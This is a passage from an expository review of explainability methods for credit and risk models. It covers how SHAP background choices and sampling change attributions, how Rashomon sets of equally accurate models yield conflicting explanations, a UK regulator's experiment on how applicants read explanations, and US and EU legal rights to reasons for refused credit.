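People who agree to use Shapley values still have to decide what replaces a feature when it is absent. Take the lender's applicant with all three facts, and suppose that income and savings go together for 90% of applicants while the postcode is a coin toss. Five definitions give these shares:

| What replaces the absent facts | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
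| "no" for every fact (baseline SHAP) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a separate random applicant's value for each fact | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| the values of one random applicant (interventional SHAP) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| the values of an applicant who matches the revealed facts (conditional SHAP) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| the values of one random refused applicant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The shares in the top and bottom rows add up to 1, because they compare the applicant with people the lender refuses. Those in the other rows add up to 1/2, because the lender approves half of all applicants. The postcode's part of the total ranges from a third to a fifteenth, even though all the calculations are correct. An auditor who saw only the conditional values might think the postcode hardly matters.

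In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested whether this choice affects people's decisions. They compared eight definitions on five data sets about risk, including real transactions that a company had to check for fraud. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each, they saw a model's score, usually with an explanation based on one of the definitions.

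No definition reliably improved participants' accuracy more than having no explanation. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, with standard errors of about 0.2, so moderate effects remain possible. The definitions did affect confidence. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional values and 1.49 times as high with a baseline of average values. Participants found the explanations clearest when the definition sampled each absent feature separately, and least clear when it set absent features to zero.

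Oliveira e Silva and colleagues produced the explanations with amortised explainers so that differences in computing methods would not affect the comparison. They argue that the results therefore reflect the definitions and not approximation error. This is doubtful for two of the definitions. The explainer for conditional values ranked the correct feature first only 63% of the time, and the one that used counterfactuals as the background only 53%. These two definitions raised confidence the most, so participants seem to have gained confidence from explanations that often ranked the wrong feature first.

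### Five runs of the same method

SHAP can give different explanations even after the user has chosen the method and the definition, because it usually takes the background data from a random sample. Suppose that each of the lender's three facts is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other two. Each fact's share for the applicant with all three is then 0.17. An outsider draws an ordinary sample of 100 background applicants, of whom 45 have an income, 55 have savings and 50 have the postcode. If the facts are unrelated within the sample, the shares become 0.18 for income, 0.15 for savings and 0.17 for the postcode. No share has moved by more than 0.013, but income now ranks first even though the lender treats all three facts alike, and another sample could put savings first.

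Hwang and colleagues measured how often such changes happen. They use "explanation multiplicity" more narrowly, to mean differences between repeated runs of one method on the same query. They tested five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. For each person in the test data, they ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, with 100 background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They also tried CTE, a method that selects background rows to represent the whole data set better than a random sample.

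These are the results for the FT-Transformer on three data sets:

| Data set | Features | People tested | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature, random rows | Same, with CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a set of consumer credit records, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in more than 40% of cases. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. The top of the ranking was much more stable on the other two data sets, but the set of the top three features still differed in 28% to 30% of pairs of runs. It differed in 24% of pairs on a fourth data set, of American incomes, and in 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

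The rankings probably vary because many features have small and similar shares, so a slight change can reorder them. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, and a model that predicts a low risk for nearly everyone leaves little to divide among the features. On these data, the rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied more than those for uncertain ones, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

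Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between explanations, the square root of the summed squared differences between their shares. Almost no pairs on any of the four data sets were far enough apart to count as disagreeing. They call this an illusion of stability, but their two thresholds were not equally strict. Any change in the top three features counted as disagreement, while the distance had to exceed about 0.125 on Give Me Some Credit. The average distance between an explanation from 100 random rows and one from the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. So few pairs disagreed by distance mostly because the shares were small. Hwang and colleagues are still right that a small distance can hide a change in ranking, which matters because practitioners read rankings. But a change in order is less serious when the two features are nearly equal than when they are far apart.

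One way to get nearly the same result on every run is to use K-means, which replaces the background data with 100 typical records, one for each cluster in the data. However, for the decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. Hwang and colleagues note that the typical records define a different background, so K-means may be measuring something slightly different. For a user who wants a comparison with the real population, its results are consistently inaccurate.

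Their most striking example is a German loan applicant to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The five runs ranked the features as follows:

| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs that put it in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account status | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Size of the loan | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of the loan | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
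| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in this applicant's top three in four or more of the runs. This applicant is an extreme case, because the median applicant in the same data has three features that meet that standard. But someone who saw only one run could not tell whether the case was extreme or typical.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that needs the least computing time is to decide which question the explanation should answer before choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, so that readers know, for example, what replaced absent features and which reference the method used. The checklist takes almost no computing time and would prevent much of the confusion between methods, but someone still has to find out what the reader wants to know.

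Fidelity scores also conflict, so choosing the method with the highest score is less objective than it sounds. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* examines this conflict for tabular data. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a test that starts by removing the most important features favoured a baseline of zero, while a test that adds the important features back favoured a background restricted to cases with particular model outputs. A user who relies on fidelity scores therefore has to choose which test to use.

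Because explanations vary randomly between runs, each should be computed several times. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting each feature's median share, its range of shares and ranks, and how often it reaches the top three. For the 9,000 borrowers, five runs take about five days on one GPU. This summary is also harder to read than a single list. The German loan applicant would learn, in effect, that SHAP could not identify stable main reasons.

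Averaging the runs produces a single list again. When each run covers every coalition, the average of five runs with 100 background rows equals the result of one run with all 500 rows, so averaging takes as much computing time as using the larger background. Raising the background from 100 to 1,600 rows on Give Me Some Credit reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, a single run with 1,600 rows for all 9,000 borrowers would take 16 days.

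More background rows can't remove variation that comes from sampling coalitions. On Diabetes, which has eight features, using all 313 training rows eliminated the differences between runs. On German Credit, which has 16, the runs used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, and the neural networks' top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs. Müller and colleagues report that Captum, a widely available library, used far fewer samples by default, 25 for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME, which was too few for many of their networks.

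Averaging across different methods is a bad idea unless they measure the same thing. In the credit-score example, the applicant's year in the job is worth +3 compared with zero and −9 compared with the average applicant. The mean, −3, is wrong for both comparisons. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. That changes the model rather than explaining the one already in use, and two methods that agree can both be misleading.

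*GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs for which the explanations agree. When income and savings are correlated, interventional and conditional SHAP give different values across all the lender's applicants. But among applicants with a steady income, savings and postcode are independent, so the two versions agree if the background contains only those applicants. The drawback is that income then gets no share of the attribution, because everyone in the group has a steady income.

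When several explanations are true as a matter of logic, the obvious remedy is to show more than one. Wachter and colleagues recommended this for counterfactuals in 2017, and software such as DiCE, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used in their audit, can search for a varied set. For the lender's applicant with only an income, two counterfactuals cover every one-step change. But if a lender required 15 of 30 facts and an applicant had 13, there would be 136 ways to gain the missing two. Leaving out changes that the applicant can't make would shorten the list, but only someone who knows the applicant's circumstances can identify them.

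## Equally accurate models that give different explanations

A lender can usually train many models of about the same accuracy on the same records, and these models can rely on different features. An explanation can therefore describe one model perfectly and still mislead people about what the records show.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a linear regression that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three equations Breiman gives as an example, only one variable appears more than once, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation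 and −13.2 in another.

Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

The *Rashomon set* contains all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

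Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the margin. Some researchers set the margin as a percentage of the lowest error instead of a fixed amount.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every record, and the outcome equals their common value. One model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and a third outputs their average. If a feature's importance is its weight, the importances of x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0) in the first model, (0, 1) in the second and (1/2, 1/2) in the third. The three models make identical predictions for every record, so no accuracy test on such data can distinguish them.

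The weights (1, 0) are a perfectly faithful explanation of the first model. But a reader who concluded that x₂ is useless would be wrong, because a model can leave out x₁ and fit the data just as well. A model fits the data as long as its two weights add up to 1, so 3x₁ − 2x₂ also fits, even though it gives x₂ a negative weight.

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features cause a milder form of the same problem. In a linear regression on two features that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, either weight can move up to √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) from its best value before the model leaves the Rashomon set. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.10 for uncorrelated features, 0.23 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.71 at 0.99. If both best weights are 0.5, the set at 0.99 includes models in which one of them is −0.21. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), which computes many near-optimal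 sparse linear models, reports that feature 599 appeared where feature 600 should have been, with a similar importance score. The two features were probably almost interchangeable.

The lender that approves anyone with at least two of three facts can have the same problem. Suppose that half of its past applicants had both a steady income and savings, the other half had neither, and the postcode was a coin toss. Three rules then match every past decision, but interventional SHAP explains the approval of an applicant with all three facts differently for each:

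| Rule | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve anyone with an income | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| approve anyone with savings | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| approve anyone with two of the three facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

SHAP gives the postcode a share of the decision under the lender's real rule, even though the postcode never affected a past decision. It does so because it combines facts from different applicants, which creates hypothetical applicants with an income and no savings.

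### How far explanations differ at equal accuracy

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured the effect on three data sets about credit and insurance. For each data set, they trained logistic regression models and two kinds of neural network, using 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,224 models. They kept the 36 models that best ranked risky people above safe ones. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the random seed.

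They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model they had kept. All models shared the same 100 background rows and the same sampled coalitions, so the differences come from the models and not from randomness between SHAP runs. The table shows how often two models gave the same person different explanations. Two top-three lists count as different if they contain different features, or the same features with different signs. A contradiction means that a leading feature raised the predicted risk under one model and lowered it under the other.

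| Data set | What varied | Different top three | Contradiction in top three | Contradiction in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | settings and seed | 79.4% | 36.5% | 54.9% |
| UCI Credit Card | seed only | 51.1% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | settings and seed | 59.9% | 11.1% | 29.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | seed only | 35.6% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Safe Driver | settings and seed | 76.6% | 13.0% | 23.6% |
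| Safe Driver | seed only | 43.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A contradiction between two explanations is more serious than a difference in their top three reasons, and contradictions were much rarer when only the seed varied. The 36 best models were also trained on different random portions of the data, so the differences between their explanations don't come from the settings alone. But a lender could have deployed any of them, and on the credit-card data, the explanations for more than a third of the pairs of models contradicted each other about one of the main reasons.

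Whether models agreed on a prediction was a poor guide to whether they agreed on its explanation. On two of the data sets, uncertainty about a person's prediction had almost no correlation with how much the explanations varied, and on Give Me Some Credit the correlation was weak to moderate. Brunet and colleagues also proved that in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, correlation between features widens the range of values a weight can take.

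Researchers trained 200 networks on an artificial data set with two features and kept the most accurate 3%, all between 93.3% and 93.6% accurate. The nearest point at which the decision would flip sometimes moved considerably from one network to another, so a recommended change that works under one could fail under another. They did not measure how much recommended changes differ on real data.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, studied this problem in AutoGluon and H2O, two software packages that train many models automatically and return the best. Someone could search through the near-best models for one with a convenient explanation, a practice known as *x-hacking*. To measure the opportunity for it, they find the feature that the largest share of near-best models rank among their top k:

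XHack = 1 − (largest share of near-best models that have any one feature in their top k)

Across 28 data sets, the typical score was close to zero for AutoGluon at small margins and clearly higher for H2O. The researchers attribute the gap to how the packages build models. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers ranked features by weights for H2O's neural networks and by shuffling each feature's values for most other models.

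An XHack score of zero shows only that the models share a leading feature. It does not rule out manipulation of the explanation, although they write that it does. If all ten near-best models rank income first, and five rank postcode second while five rank it last, XHack is zero for k = 2. A lender could still pick a model in which postcode looks unimportant.

### Ranges of importance

One remedy is to describe the whole Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a feature by how much its error grows when the feature's values are scrambled. They report the lowest and highest reliance over all good models, a range called *model class reliance*. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model relies on the feature, and if the highest is near zero, no good model relies on it much.

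For the two identical features, each range starts at zero because a good model can use the other feature instead. The ranges don't show that a good model needs at least one of the two. Dong and Rudin's *variable importance cloud* shows this by plotting all the feature importances of each good model together, but it becomes hard to read with many features.

The ranges also depend on which records are in the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023) found that both the size of the Rashomon set and the range of reliance changed considerably when they resampled a data set. Their method therefore resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each sample, and reports the distribution of a feature's importance across all the sets. This is more stable than a single range, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of resamples.

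### Keeping the rankings that all good models share

Averaging the explanations of several good models can create a ranking that the data don't support. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on artificial data in which two features played symmetrical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature higher, while the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked the first feature higher. The average ranked the second feature higher. Laberge and colleagues instead keep only statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. They applied this method to the sale prices of 1,446 houses.

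1. They chose a class of models and fitted the best one. In these models each of 15 features adds or subtracts its own amount, and the price is the sum.
2. They chose the margin. A wider margin leaves fewer statements that hold for every model, so they plotted the number left against the margin and stopped at a bend in the curve. This allowed $200 of extra error, on prices from about $50,000 to $500,000.
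3. For each house, they checked that every good model predicts a price on the same side of the average. Otherwise the models don't share a prediction to explain.
4. They found each feature's lowest and highest attribution over the set, and dropped the feature if its sign could change.
5. They compared the remaining features in pairs. If one has the larger attribution in every good model, an arrow runs from it to the other. If not, the pair stays unranked.

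The result is a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs have no order. Suppose the set held only three models, with these attributions for a cheap house in thousands of dollars:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | −30 | −18 | −25 |
| First floor | −20 | −12 | −21 |
| Plot size | −10 | −13 | −9 |
| Garage | −6 | −4 | +2 |

The garage is left out of the ranking because its sign changes between models. Quality ranks above both the first floor and the plot, but those two can't be ranked against each other because model B reverses their order. The ranges for quality (18 to 30) and the first floor (12 to 21) overlap, yet quality is ahead in every model. Comparing pairs of features within each model therefore keeps rankings that would be lost by comparing only their ranges.

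For the cheapest real house, which sold for $52,000, the good models predicted between $40,000 and $83,000. Its low quality and very small first floor were the most important features. Its lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best model but raised it in some other good models, so that feature was left out of the ranking. For a house that sold for $466,000, top quality alone ranked first, followed by the very large garage, the very large first floor and the lack of a second floor, which were not ranked against each other.

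Laberge and colleagues first removed one feature from every strongly correlated pair, because they expected such pairs to make the explanations disagree more. This makes the diagrams more informative, but it hides the problem of the identical features by deciding in advance which of the two the models can use. If both had stayed in, the method might have dropped both, even if the price depended heavily on the information they share.

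Laberge and colleagues defend requiring every model to agree, even though one model out of 1,000 can then remove a ranking. They argue that a majority rule can produce circular rankings. If three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. They also point out that a model that breaks the agreement is still accurate enough to be in the set. However, which models are accurate enough depends on the margin, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good general rule for choosing it.

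### The cost of covering the set

For the house prices, Laberge and colleagues could use a formula instead of sampling. The weights of all good additive models form an ellipsoid around the best weights, and the formula gives the highest and lowest value of each attribution over that ellipsoid. The expression √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) above is a simple case of this formula.

Random forests take more work. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees to predict high incomes from the Adult census records, and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. A forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions, so the lowest attribution any of these forests can give is the average of the 798 lowest tree attributions. The researchers therefore had to explain each tree only once per person, which took an hour for 2,000 people.

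These forests are only part of the Rashomon set, and any two of them share at least 596 trees, so some of their agreement comes from the shared trees. For one woman with a low predicted chance of a high income, gender had almost no importance in any of the forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court as evidence that none of its models rely on gender. That conclusion is too strong, because other good models may exist outside this group and because the records include a relationship field, with values such as "husband" and "wife", that can stand in for gender.

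Researchers can sometimes list all the good models when these are single decision trees, but there may be a huge number. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that ten features and a depth of four can allow more than 10¹² trees. Their algorithm, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. It found most sets of up to a million trees in under 10 seconds and was up to 100 times faster than the previous method.

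A user may not need that many trees. Arslan and colleagues compared feature-importance rankings from smaller sets of trees with those from the best 10,000. The top five features closely matched on 26 of 29 data sets with 100 trees, and on 19 with a single tree. The complete rankings closely matched on only 17 data sets with 100 trees and 5 with one. Even 10,000 trees can be a tiny part of the full set, so the comparison doesn't show what the remaining trees would add.

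For most other models, researchers have to sample. The usual approach, described in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), is to retrain from different random starting points and keep the models that are accurate enough. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) sample across several types of model at once. Researchers can prove from a sample that good models disagree, but not that they all agree, because a model outside the sample may differ. Ranges of feature importance computed from a sample are therefore never wider than the true ranges, and are usually narrower.

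### When the other models matter

Only the model a lender used is relevant to explaining its decision about an applicant, even if other models were equally accurate. Suppose the lender uses the rule "approve anyone with an income" and refuses an applicant who has savings but no income. Only an income would change that decision. Knowing that an equally accurate model would have accepted savings doesn't help the applicant, and an explanation averaged over both models would describe neither correctly.

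*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle for judging explanations called *model relativism*. An explanation should change when the model's internal workings change, even if its predictions don't. The paper's own test, AXE, measures how well a model's predictions can be recovered from only the features that the explanation ranks highest. It can't distinguish between two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. If a model uses only x₁, an explanation that names x₂ instead would still get a perfect score.

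When the explanation is also advice, the objection holds only until the model is replaced. An applicant may spend a year building up savings and then find that the lender has switched to a model in which savings have no effect. Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may be worth very little, or even do harm, without a guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

The objection also assumes that someone can examine the deployed model. Laberge and colleagues couldn't examine COMPAS, so they studied models that predict its scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant who scored 6 with a 54-year-old white defendant who scored 3. Race accounted for part of the difference in the model with the lowest loss, but it had the opposite sign in some models whose loss was within 2% of that. Age raised the younger man's score in every model within that range and was the most important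 feature. Like the other imitations of COMPAS, these models can't show whether COMPAS itself uses race.

People who want to learn about the world need the other equally accurate models even if they have full access to the deployed one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of geneticists who want to know which genes carry unique information about a trait. If two genes always occur together, a model may use only one, and a faithful explanation of that model will give the other gene no importance. Rudin (2025) concludes more generally in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers can't tell which of many equally good models generated the data. Even a feature that every good model needs may only be a proxy for an unmeasured cause. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies the idea of a Rashomon set to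 explanations themselves, to improve predictions.

The other models also matter when a lender has to justify the model it chose. Brunet and colleagues found that two equally good models disagreed on 4% to 13% of decisions when each approved half of all applicants. Heilmann and colleagues argue that when models disagree, the result depends on an arbitrary choice as well as on the evidence, and that the people affected should be able to find this out.

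Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement between the models' predictions. One of their methods finds the two models that differ most, checks which is less accurate on the disputed cases, and moves its predictions towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models. Repeating this often brought disagreement close to zero with little effect on accuracy. But models that make the same predictions can still have different explanations, as the example of identical features shows. Because the corrected predictions come from many edited models, Haghighat and colleagues suggest fitting a single interpretable model to them, though that model may lose some fidelity.

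A lender may also have to justify using a particular feature. An explanation of the deployed model can show an auditor that it uses the postcode, but not whether it needs to. If an equally accurate model doesn't use the postcode, the lender can't justify the feature on grounds of accuracy. Arslan and colleagues similarly scored the ten million most accurate trees for a data set on how equally they treated two groups, so that a user can look for a fairer tree among them.

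## Who chooses the explanation, and what readers and the law make of it

A lender that can choose among equally accurate models can also choose among explanations of the model it uses. The lender that approves anyone for whom at least two of three facts are true could publish "we approve people with a steady income" or "we approve people from the favoured postcode". Each rule matches the lender's decisions for six of the eight kinds of applicant, so they have equal fidelity. The lender can therefore show the public the rule that sounds prudent rather than the one that sounds like discrimination.

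### Equal fidelity, unequal approval rates

Suppose the applicants come from two groups of equal size. Nine in ten members of group A live in the favoured postcode, compared with one in ten members of group B. In both groups, each member has a 50% chance of having an income and, independently, a 50% chance of having savings.

| Rule | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Fidelity in each group |
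|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's real rule | 70% | 30% | |
| "Steady income" | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| "Favoured postcode" | 90% | 10% | 75% |

A regulator who saw only the income rule and its fidelity would think that the lender approves both groups equally often. But the rule's errors in group A are mostly refusals of people whom the lender approves, and its errors in group B are mostly approvals of people whom the lender refuses. Breaking the fidelity down by group wouldn't reveal this, because fidelity counts both kinds of error the same way and is 75% in both groups.

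Higher fidelity limits this but doesn't prevent it. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of cases in each group can still hide a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. If the 95% is an average over all applicants and group B is a tenth of them, all the errors could fall in group B, making the surrogate wrong for half the group. Researchers have found high-fidelity surrogates that look much fairer than the models they describe, so a fidelity score alone isn't enough to certify an explanation.

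### An experiment with 8,860 readers

Even an accurate explanation may not help its reader. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant played the applicant in five invented credit-card applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's true details, the decision and the lender's explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make errors and earned money for correct answers.

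The algorithm was a small decision tree, trained on real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of its five decisions were correct. The other three were mistaken refusals:

- The lender's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The tree refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt-collection accounts alone.
- The tree refused an applicant with an income of £280,000 without considering income at all.

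The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The *data list* showed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, with the source of each and its average among past applicants, but not which ones the tree had used. The *features* version showed only the information the tree had used, with how important each piece was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The *combined* version added averages and sources to the features version. The fourth version also gave the exact rule behind the decision.

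The table gives the results for the data list, and the difference in percentage points for the other versions.

| Outcome | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
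| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were less likely to notice when it worked badly. The applicant with £280,000 had a late payment, had paid off only 2% of existing credit and was using 80% of the credit limit. The rule in the message correctly stated that this combination led to a refusal. About 31% of the people who saw the rule challenged the decision, compared with 51% of those who saw only the data list. Low fidelity can't be the cause of this difference, because the tree was simple enough to describe exactly.

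Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. Extra information may make errors harder to spot, or a description of the algorithm's logic may lead readers to check whether the lender followed the rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The second reason fits the results better, because the features version was shorter than the data list and still did worse on both cases of bad logic. The data list may also have helped simply because it repeated the applicant's high income, which the other versions left out of the message.

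The overall scores need some caution. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that the researchers settled on five percentage points as a meaningful difference after consulting policy and academic experts. The overall drops for the features and combined versions are smaller than that, although the drops for the two cases of bad logic are larger. The overall score also depends on the mix of errors, so if a real lender's mistakes came mostly from wrong data, the features version might help its applicants slightly.

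What counted as a correct answer is also debatable, because someone could reasonably think that a late payment and a nearly exhausted credit limit justify a refusal whatever the applicant earns. The only correct refusal in the experiment was an easy case, an applicant who had four debt-collection accounts and was using 96% of the credit limit. Nearly everyone accepted it, so we can't tell from this case whether the data list also makes people challenge reasonable refusals that are less clear-cut.

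The explanations that were less helpful for spotting bad logic were more helpful in another task, in which participants saw a correctly refused application and picked the change most likely to get it accepted. With the data list, 67% answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% with the other versions. A lender's choice of explanation might therefore depend on whether it wants to help applicants improve their chances or contest its decisions.

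### Confidence, and the number of explanations

People who saw the more detailed explanations said they would feel more confident about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, but they noticed fewer of the errors that were worth objecting to. In the fraud-detection experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some explanations similarly raised confidence without reliably improving accuracy. Belton and colleagues conclude that firms should test what people do with an explanation and not rely on whether they like it. In their experiment, at least 92% of each group found the information helpful, so asking about helpfulness would hardly have distinguished the best version from the worst.

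Adding averages and sources to the features version made little difference to the overall score, but adding the rule lowered it by a further three points. Belton and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people more information about a model can make its mistakes harder to detect.

Neither experiment tested showing people several alternative explanations. For example, the lender could tell an approved applicant with all three facts that income and savings were enough, and that income and the postcode were also enough. Only the second explanation would reveal that the postcode counts. But the applicant might treat it as one more rule to check, without asking whether the rule is fair.

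### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, not a description of the model. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reason or reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

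Regulation B requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered and to include every principal one. The regulation does not define a measure of fidelity, and nobody outside the lender has to check the reasons before the letter goes out, though a regulator or a court may examine them later.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about how to find the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for time in the current job:

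| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for time in job | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 22 | income (15 points) |
| Applicants who only just passed | 25 | 20 | time in job (10 points) |

Both methods are acceptable, but they produce different leading reasons. Choosing between them is the same choice as selecting background data in SHAP, and the refused applicant will usually not know that the lender made it.

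### The European ruling on credit scores

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union required more than a list of factors as an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit-scoring company, had relied on trade secrecy. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) recount in *Explaining Explainability* that the customer later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but couldn't find out how the company had produced the original one.

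The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. It did not specify how many reasons the company must give. Bauer and colleagues think the Court had in mind a local counterfactual explanation, which would show the customer what to change to get a different score. If so, a single counterfactual might be enough, even if several others are equally true.

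The words "actually applied" in effect require fidelity. A surrogate that reproduces a score using different features would not describe the procedure the company applied. But the ruling does not require a fidelity test or a routine outside check. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets can't simply refuse to provide the information. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that secrecy doesn't prevent disclosure to an authority or a court, which must then weigh the interests on both sides. An official may therefore see the real method, but only after somebody has started a dispute.

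A newer European law on consumer credit is more specific. Bauer and colleagues note that it entitles consumers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and that its preamble also mentions the main variables. Consumers can also ask for a person to review the decision. The law comes closer to requiring several reasons, but it still doesn't require anyone to compare the explanation with the model.

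### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the current wording of another right to an explanation, under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article sets no minimum number of reasons and does not require explanations to be checked for fidelity.

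Explaining the system's role in a decision is harder than it sounds. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, every message stated that the algorithm helped staff find risky applications and did not make decisions on its own. Even so, only 46% of participants who saw the data list could identify this role, and only 34% of those who also saw the rule. The rule ended with an instruction to accept or reject the application, which may have led people to think that the algorithm decided alone.

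The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed several parts of it, but not Article 86. However, the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so it probably has little practical force before then.

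Some applicants may have to wait longer. Under the amended transition rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the rules mean a private lender could keep an old scoring system and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

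Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, concludes that this excludes cases where a person can get an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the law behind the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Article 86 may therefore be useful mainly for decisions in which a person relied partly on an AI system's output.

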